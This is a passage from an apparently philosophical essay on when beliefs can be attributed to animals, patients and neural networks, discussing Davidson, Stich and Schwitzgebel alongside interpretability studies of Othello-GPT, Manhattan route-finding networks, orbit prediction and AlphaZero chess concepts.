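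Comparison with ourselves is hardest when the believer's surrounding beliefs are rich but very unlike ours. According to the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer of East Africa held that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. To understand the report, we have to imagine saying this sincerely, which is easiest if we suppose we have gone mad. An anthropologist's account of Nuer life lets us imagine a rational person saying it instead. But the more of our own beliefs we replace with Nuer ones, the less confident we can be that "ox" is the right word for what they have in mind. Stich recommends keeping the believers' own words in such cases and explaining how they use them, much as we do with "phlogiston".

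### The oak and the maple

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think, and Davidson retold it in "Rational Animals" to disagree. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't notice and runs on to the oak, where it paws at the trunk and barks at the branches. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

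Suppose that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, and there seems to be no good way to decide. If we read the report as *de re*, it only identifies the tree, like the report that Nora thinks Number 42 is asleep. But Nora thought of the whale as the big thing out there, and Davidson doubted that we could say how the dog thinks of the oak. He argued that the dog can't think of it as a tree unless it has many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He gave no fixed list of required beliefs. He thought that a person likewise needs many related beliefs to believe that there is a gun in a drawer.

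This is a persuasive reason to think that the dog lacks our concept of a tree, but a weaker reason to think that it has no belief at all. Davidson had a separate argument for the second claim. According to Murphy's teaching notes on "Rational Animals", Davidson held that a creature has beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief may be mistaken, and that it can learn this only by communicating with others. Murphy imagines two monkeys that scream and climb a tree when they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as it would to a gazelle, and the other can notice that the reaction is wrong. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake but, on Davidson's view, could never have the idea that it had made one.

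If the cat miaows from the maple, the dog will probably leave the oak. Davidson could say, perhaps rightly, that the dog has changed what it is doing without thinking that it was wrong. But it is unclear why someone who wants to explain the barking should require more than the dog's readiness to correct itself.

Stich discusses a similar dog, Fido, who has chased a squirrel and is barking under an oak. To explain the barking, we naturally say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree. But Fido might have chased a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel just as eagerly, and he has little grasp of the difference between living and non-living things. Stich coins the word "furrel" for everything that Fido can't tell apart from a squirrel. If Fido chases the machine up the tree, we could say that he has a false belief that it is a squirrel or a true belief that it is a furrel. A person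 who can't tell a wallaby from a small kangaroo can still have beliefs about wallabies by deferring to other speakers. Fido has no other speakers to defer to, so deference can't make "squirrel" the better word.

In an earlier paper, Stich concluded that conflicts like this left the question of animal belief without an answer. By 1983 he thought "Fido believes the squirrel is up the tree" could be true in one conversation and false in another, even about the same dog at the same moment. Likewise, the report about Malcolm's dog is true if we want to know why the dog is barking at the oak, but false if we want to know whether it can tell oaks from maples.

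Stich also challenges the step from "we can't say what it believes" to "it has no beliefs". We can imagine a line of people, each with nearly the same opinions as the next, with us at one end and people we cannot understand at all at the other. The people at the far end may reason as we do and manage their lives better. Stich reports the argument that it would be parochial to deny that they have a conceptual scheme. He thinks they could have states very like beliefs even if none of our sentences fitted those states.

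A dog is a more difficult case, because its reasoning also differs from ours. But Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that many human beliefs cannot be fully expressed in sentences either. We have beliefs about what coffee smells like and how a friend's face looks, and taxi drivers have something like a mental map of their city. A description of your friend's face would fit many people you would never mistake for your friend. They think this variety explains how animals and small children can have beliefs like ours without language. On this view, a report of the dog's belief, like a description of a face, leaves out much of what the dog relies on, such as the smell of the cat. The word "oak" also adds a distinction that the dog may not make.

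Hutto and Satne (2018), in *Demystifying Davidson*, go further and propose that a mind can be directed at things in the world without representing them as being a certain way. The dog's mind could then be directed at the cat and the tree even though the dog has no belief that a sentence could state. This would preserve much of what Davidson said while allowing the dog a mind, but it makes the dog's mistake harder to describe. The obvious description, that the dog took the cat to be in the oak when it was in the maple, implies that the dog represented the cat's location.

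### Matching a profile

Perhaps we should just describe which of the usual signs of the belief Mrs T showed, and stop asking whether she really had it. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a view of this kind. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will usually say so if asked, go to the fridge for a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. According to Schwitzgebel, to have the belief is just to match this profile well enough in the respects that matter in the context. No single item is necessary or sufficient. Even feeling agreement when one hears the belief stated isn't enough, because people sometimes feel it without understanding the words.

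Schwitzgebel calls such a profile a "dispositional stereotype". The phrase can be confusing, because Putnam uses "stereotype" for a description of the things a belief is about, such as whales. Schwitzgebel's profile describes the believer. Someone who believes that whales are fish will include whales in a list of fish and be surprised to see a whale suckling a calf. Nora can match this profile well even if the stereotype of whales is badly wrong.

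A believer may have a good excuse for not matching the whole profile. Joe still believes there is beer in his fridge if he keeps quiet about it because he is stingy or because a gunman has told him to. If he knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks that Budweiser isn't beer, he matches only part of the profile. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case and not try to settle whether Joe has the belief. Mrs T is probably another in-between case, because she would say that McKinley was assassinated but would not conclude that he was dead.

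Moore and Botterill object that in-between cases have different causes, and that knowing someone matches a profile to some degree doesn't help us identify the cause. They discuss two of Schwitzgebel's own examples. In one, you gradually forget that an old friend is called Konstantin, until you can pick out his name only from a list. Moore and Botterill think your brain still stores the name but has trouble retrieving it. In the other, Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, plans another route and tells his wife, then drives towards the bridge as usual the next morning. He may have two contradictory beliefs, or he may have fallen back on habit because he was too tired to use what he knew.

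They are right that these explanations are more informative than a partial match. For example, a reminder would help Ben at once, whereas you might need several hints to recall Konstantin's name. But the distinction between storing and retrieving doesn't settle Mrs T's case, because she can retrieve her sentence about McKinley whenever someone asks. Her case depends on whether a stored sentence keeps its meaning after she has lost almost all the beliefs connected with it. We can't decide that from a theory of storage without a theory of what gives the sentence its meaning.

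Their other objection is that most beliefs have no profile of their own, because what people do also depends on what they want and what else they believe. Most of us would not drink from a cup that we thought contained hemlock, but Socrates did. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train. And it is hard to think of anything that people typically do because they believe that Napoleon died on St Helena, except say so when asked. Schwitzgebel can treat unusual desires as excuses, as he does with Joe, but he would need a great many of them. A more modest version of his view avoids much of this trouble. On that version, the claim is only that we go by the profile when we report beliefs, whatever beliefs turn out to be. Moore and Botterill agree that the dispositions in the profile can be evidence of belief.

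### Believing with an asterisk

The disagreement matters more for machines, because a machine might match the profile while working very differently inside from a human. In a 2025 paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel imagines an alien built as differently from us as possible. It recoils at the sight of plaid dungarees, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say, without asking what is inside its head, that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

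The alien also has the appropriate feelings, however, and Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is part of what we care about when we ascribe beliefs. He expects people to disagree for a long time about whether any machine is conscious. So he introduces "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that has the right effects on behaviour whether or not there is any experience. A language model believes* that P if, roughly:

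- it consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly;
- it often brings up P when P bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P, claims not to know, or denies what obviously follows from P;
- it usually draws conclusions from P together with its other beliefs* when they matter to the text;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

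Mrs T would meet the first condition for "McKinley was assassinated" and fail the fourth. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in the right order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they came close for common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and he warned that this was changing fast.

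Schwitzgebel expects people to find it hardest to avoid talking of belief when they deal with robots. Suppose a nurse's assistant robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday and someone has since moved them. If the robot goes straight to the drawer and asks who moved the pills, people will say it thought they were there. He predicts that they will eventually drop the asterisk and "believe" will simply mean this. Attributing this belief to the robot would help a nurse predict where it will go, but it would not tell her whether the robot thinks of the pills as medicine or only as objects to carry to a bed.

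### Rhymes that do not rhyme

When a person defines a concept well, we often take that as evidence that they have the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a good definition may be a poor guide to whether a language model has the concept. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haikus incorrectly and get every example wrong in the same way. Human misunderstandings tend to be regular like this, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal them.

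Mancoridis and colleagues state the idea formally. Let an interpretation f of a concept give each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, the value 1 if it counts as correct and 0 if it doesn't. Let f\* be the right interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

If f is an interpretation a human might have, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

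So a person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly has the concept. But a model may interpret the concept in a way no human would, and could then agree with f\* on every question in S and still be wrong on others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone was a definition, and the models gave a correct one 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. These are the average results for concepts that the models had defined correctly:

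| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers, so a model that guessed would get half the questions wrong and have a rate of 1.

A model can define a concept correctly and still make surprising mistakes when applying it. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

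But the rates may exaggerate how little the models understood. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes they think a person with the concept would not make, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and still fail to construct a game that has one. Some tasks also tested much more than the concept. One required a model to fill a three-by-three payoff table with numbers that were all different and produce an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, which are outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory task of this kind, but there were at most nine of them. For the psychological biases, the correct answers came from experts' majority judgements about Reddit posts, on which sensible people might disagree.

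Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that asking for one definition may be too easy a test. When they also required correct answers to several classification questions, the models did only modestly better on further questions. This is good evidence that the easy test was not the whole problem, though it does not show that people would have done better.

They also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. Nine models, the first seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, produced examples and non-examples of each concept and later judged their own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers in about 32% of cases. The rate was far lower for two models trained to reason at length before answering, at 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and under 2% for o3-mini. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced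 them, so its figures don't describe current systems.

A model can agree with itself and still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 was on about half of the editing tasks. If a model makes the same mistake every time, an interpreter can consider whether it has a slightly different concept, as we might with a friend who always calls ketches "yawls". But if it contradicts itself from one conversation to the next, no single alternative concept will fit its answers. In another test, the models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their answers, and about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues count each such case as a sign of misunderstanding, but some could be slips. In one of their examples, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its answer wrong.

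GPT-4o only partly resembles Mrs T. She had one sentence left and could not explain it, but her reasoning was sound, and she said so when she didn't know something. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and say much else about poetry, yet it failed to use what it had explained. In Stich's terms, Mrs T lacked the surrounding beliefs, whereas the model's problem was in the causal pattern. The boy who can recite E = mc² is a closer comparison, though it would be very unusual for such a boy to explain the equation as well as a textbook does. A talk abstract, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), claims more generally that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, including animals, children and patients with brain injuries.

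Telling someone that GPT-4o knew what an ABAB rhyme scheme is would therefore be true if they only want an explanation, but misleading if they want a poem. GPT-4o may have chosen the wrong word because it had the information about rhyme but failed to use it while writing, as Ben failed to use what he knew about the bridge. Or it may have had nothing that connected its definition to the sounds of words until someone asked about them. Its answers fit both explanations, but its activations while it was choosing the word might fit only one.

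## A game-playing network and a route-finding network: probing for a board and a map

Activations are easiest to interpret when a network does only one thing and we know what it would need to track. Board games and street maps are useful because at each moment there is one correct board or location to compare the activations with. Researchers have studied a network that learned the game Othello from lists of moves, and others that learned to find routes through Manhattan from lists of turns. In both cases, later work revised the first account of what the network had learned. We can report what these networks believe without supposing that they are conscious, if we use "belief" for what Schwitzgebel calls belief*, a state with the right effects on behaviour.

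### Othello without a board

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. A move can therefore change the colour of discs several squares away, so you can't tell which moves are legal next from the last few moves alone.

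Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). It received no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are adjacent. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

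Memorizing games could not explain the network's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. The linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, both kinds got at least 25% wrong.

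To find out whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

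So the network seemed to represent the board, though in a complicated form. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to do some of the computing itself, in which case we might credit the network with the probe's work.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes were right 99.6% of the time with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

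The new labels suit the network's task, which is to predict moves for Black and White in turn. The same rule determines which moves are legal for both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which confirmed the result, points out that applying this rule requires only knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. "Mine" refers to the discs of whichever player is about to move, so the label doesn't imply that the network takes a side.

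A short game shows how the two sets of labels are related. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc along a diagonal.

| Square | Start (Black to move) | After C5 (White to move) | After C6 (Black to move) |
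|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| C6 | empty | empty | white, "yours" |
| D4 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D5 | white, "yours" | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| E4 | white, "yours" | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| E5 | black, "mine" | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |

The disc on D5 turns over twice but is "yours" throughout. The disc on E4 never turns over, but it is "yours", then "mine", then "yours" again. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other:

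- Black to move: "mine" = black, "yours" = white
- White to move: "mine" = white, "yours" = black

Usually we can tell whose turn it is by counting the moves, because Black moves after an even number. This can fail when a player has no legal move and must pass, because the list of moves does not show passes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time immediately after a pass, so it seems to take most passes into account.

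The conversion also explains why the first linear probes failed. A "mine" signal is evidence that a disc is black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. A linear probe gives the signal one fixed weight, so it can't change how it reads the signal depending on whose turn it is, as a nonlinear probe can. The doubt about nonlinear probes was therefore partly right, because they were probably doing the conversion, but the board they converted was already in the network.

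Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the network's board. To turn a disc over, they added the "mine" direction from their probe to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also make the network predict moves as if a disc had never been there. Some of the network's components attended only to one player's moves, which is further evidence that the network works in terms of "mine" and "yours".

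Garg has since asked how much of the board one could guess without working out which discs turn over. A classifier given only who had placed each disc, and when, labelled 80% of squares correctly as black or white. The linear probe for black and white did worse, so it was no evidence that the network represented the board. When the squares were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, the same sort of classifier was right 81% of the time and the linear probe 99%. Researchers who had used only linear probes and their own labels, black and white, would have had no good reason to ascribe any beliefs about the board to this network.

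Suppose Black has just played C5. The network believes that D5 is black, with the correction that it classes the disc as belonging to the opponent of whoever moves next. We often make similar corrections for people. If Nora says on Tuesday that she is going to the aquarium tomorrow, we can report on Friday that she believed she was going on Wednesday, even if she had no idea what day it was. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the term "bridge principles" for the rules that connect Othello-GPT's states to the game, such as the convention that a certain token stands for a certain square. The rule for converting "mine" into a color is another such principle.

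The correction is exact, which it was not for Nora's "fish". Once we know whose turn it is, the two ways of sorting agree on every disc, whereas Nora's way and ours disagreed about the whale. We also don't have to borrow a word from the network, as we do from Priestley when we report his beliefs about phlogiston. We can ignore the correction if we only want to predict the next move, but not if we want to change the network's activations, because there is no single direction for "black" to push them in.

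### One rule or many?

A person who learns Othello learns one rule about trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board, but the network may have learned many rules that each work in only one place. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that earlier researchers had found. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

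Singh and colleagues looked for more units like this by trying to match each one with a short series of yes-or-no questions about particular squares. This worked fairly well for 913 of the 2,048 units in one late layer. When they switched off the units they had linked to a particular pattern of discs, the network's probability for a move fell almost twice as much if that pattern made the move legal as it did if a different pattern made it legal. Based on this evidence, some researchers think Othello-GPT has a collection of rules of thumb, while others have interpreted it as having a model of the game.

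But these rules still rely on a board, since the questions that matched the units were about whether a square was mine, yours or empty. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier layers seem to build up the position across many units, and the later ones apply rules to it to find the legal moves. About half the units in the late layer did not fit any short set of questions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that sophisticated mechanisms in such networks coexist with cruder ones.

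Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and it may have used a shortcut that works when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation in its activations still changed its predictions in these positions, so it was still using the board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, replied to the doubters by training seven language models on the game. They found very similar board features in all seven, and could match features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The board is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network. The finding is weaker evidence against the objection about local rules, since all seven networks could arrive at the same board through such rules.

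The objection matters more for some belief reports than for others. "It believes that D5 is black" is about the current position, and it can be true however the network worked that out. But "It believes that trapped discs turn over" ascribes a general belief. If the network has only a separate rule for each part of the board, we should say instead that it expects the right discs to turn over in each place.

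Even reports about single squares may not be equally reliable. In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained several networks on Othello and then trained them further to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board were often still the same as those on the real one. The network seemed to have recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves, but to be less accurate about the rest. These were different networks from Othello-GPT, and the extra training tested what they would learn next as well as what they already contained. Still, we should trust such a report least when it concerns a disc that makes no difference to the next move.

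### A map drawn from directions

The Manhattan networks come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They used records of taxi rides to generate routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and then a list of compass directions. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, and a third on random walks from the starting point to the destination.

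For all three networks, almost 100% of the predicted turns were possible at the current intersection. When the first network produced a whole route between two new points, the route was the shortest one 97% of the time. From these results alone, the networks seemed to know the streets of Manhattan.

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network produce routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections to see what map its predictions implied. Their program began with the real intersections and no streets. It followed each route and drew the streets that the route needed, using real ones wherever it could. If a route went north-west from an intersection with no street in that direction, the program had to add a false one. It drew at most one street in each direction from an intersection, and it limited how long streets could be and how many could meet.

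The map drawn from the network's routes looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. Vafa and colleagues also took correct routes and randomly changed directions in them as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes did not seem to explain the network's map.

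They also tested what happened when a driver met detours. At each turn there was some chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
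| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In a third test, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation possible from one route must also be possible from the other. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. They concluded that all the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. When they applied the same tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks, the one trained on random games passed. The one trained on championship games failed, although earlier tests had shown little difference between the two.

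### Lost with a good map

We now have good evidence that the random-walk network doesn't have false beliefs about where the streets of Manhattan run, though in 2024 it was reasonable to think it did. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network and found an accurate map.

They first averaged the network's activations for each intersection. By comparing new activations with these averages, they could tell where the taxi was, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then replaced the average for the taxi's current intersection with the average for another one, a single turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network predicted the turn that would have been correct from the new intersection, which it never did without the change. Probes also identified which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89%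 accuracy for intersections left out of their training data.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activations. In training, routes typically began 9 turns from the destination, but the pairs of points used to draw the map were typically 32 turns apart. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens. The signal for another intersection can then exceed it, and the network predicts a turn that exists at that other intersection but not where the taxi is.

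A tourist with a perfect map can make the same mistake if she thinks she is one corner further along than she is. She will try to turn into streets that aren't there, and anyone who drew a map from her turns would end up with a map of an impossible city. Vafa and colleagues' comparison did not rule this out, because they added random errors, whereas a lost tourist's errors depend on where she thinks she is.

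The explanation has passed a direct test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the network handled detours better. They also re-examined the test with pairs of routes. In all 146 pairs they looked at, including the 94 that had failed the test, the activations gave the same, correct intersection for both routes. In the failed pairs, the network represented its location correctly when the two routes met and went wrong only on the difficult stretch that followed.

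When the random-walk network predicts a north-west turn at a corner where no street runs north-west, it is usually false to say that it believes there is such a street. It is better to say that it has mistaken this corner for another. As with Davidson's ketch and yawl, an interpreter must choose between two explanations, since the same wrong turn could come from a false belief about the streets or about the taxi's position. We could ask a tourist where she thinks she is, but the network outputs only turns, so researchers had to find the answer in its activations.

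The route-finding network's concept of a place may still differ a little from ours. It represents intersections with the same available turns similarly, so it confuses these most easily, often without harming its next prediction. Early in training, a smaller network of this kind grouped intersections by their available turns before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. At that stage, "It believes it is at a corner where one can go north or east" would have been a better report than one that named the corner.

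The 2024 conclusion largely stands for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in these networks, and their probes seldom found where a turn would lead. Vafa and colleagues' probe had named the current intersection correctly in over 90% of cases, but that is an average over many positions, which can be high even if the probe does poorly at some intersections. Both networks did have something like a compass, a part of the activations that indicates the direction of the destination and affects which way the taxi goes. We can truthfully say that they believe the destination lies to the north-east, but not that they know the streets in between, although an ordinary ride wouldn't reveal this.

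### Orbits and forces

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts planets has discovered gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict them well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

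They then trained it further to output the size of the force on a planet. To see what law its answers followed, they used a program that searches for a simple formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this separately for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Three of them were:

- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". None of the five formulas resembles Newton's. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

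The test was hard because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so the orbits contained little information about one of the quantities in the law, whereas the comparison system was given the masses. Still, the network clearly did not believe that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. It would also be wrong to say that it believed in a law of cosines, because it had never output a force until the researchers trained it to, and its answers then followed no single law. Nora has no opinion on whether whales are mammals, and if we made her guess which animals on a list are mammals, her guesses would not show that she held a strange theory of mammals. The network's forces look more like those guesses than like the results of a rival theory of gravity.

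Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the network's numbers for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for any other two. Even after training, these numbers only roughly reflected which intervals were close together (an R² of about 0.86). Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

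Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, using exact coordinates instead of tokens and adding a little random error to the inputs to make the predictions more robust. The networks represented different things depending on how many earlier positions they could use. When a network could use 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When a network could use only the last two, probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network that used 100 positions made better predictions.

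With two qualifications, it is plausible that one network believes in Kepler's ellipses and the other in Newton's force. The evidence is weaker than for Othello-GPT's board, because Liu and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the networks used what the probes had found. They also gave every planet a sun of the same mass, so the second network had no masses to take into account, and it would be false to say that it believes gravity depends on both masses. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a probe finds only what someone knows to look for, so the researchers could attribute these beliefs only because Kepler and Newton had already supplied the concepts.

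## Chess ideas without a human name: content we cannot yet express

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that nobody had described. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program then uses the network's output to explore possible lines of play and choose the best one.

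*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. But a strong chess network may not use human concepts in every layer. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50–65% in its deeper layers. This doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain concepts we lack. Linear probes for black and white discs also did badly on Othello-GPT, which was using "mine" and "yours", concepts we can easily state.

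### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they assume that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position and a worse line that its search had also explored. They then looked for a set of weights, w, on which the preferred line scores at least as high at every step:

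w · a⁺ₜ ≥ w · a⁻ₜ for t = 1, 2, …, T

Here a⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, a⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the worse one, and the dot for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the worse line should score higher instead. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, so that each concept depends on as few units as possible. Unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples, only AlphaZero's own preferences.

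Many of the results will be familiar ideas or will apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in its training.

They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's plan, and chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this test. Students learned faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so a concept's positions seem to share something that a network can learn.

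To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games, which removed another 27.1%. Passing this test is good evidence that a concept plays a larger part in AlphaZero's games than in human games, but weaker evidence that no human has it, because a grandmaster might understand an idea and still avoid it as too risky.

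### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. Each player first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

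| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If the ten scores that changed had each been as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a more impressive result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because gains and losses spread this way across the concepts should give one of at least 0.3. Each player also studied different concepts, so we can't tell whether a second person would have learned the same one. Schut and colleagues call the study only a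 proof of concept.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. The players may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general, without learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves all the time.

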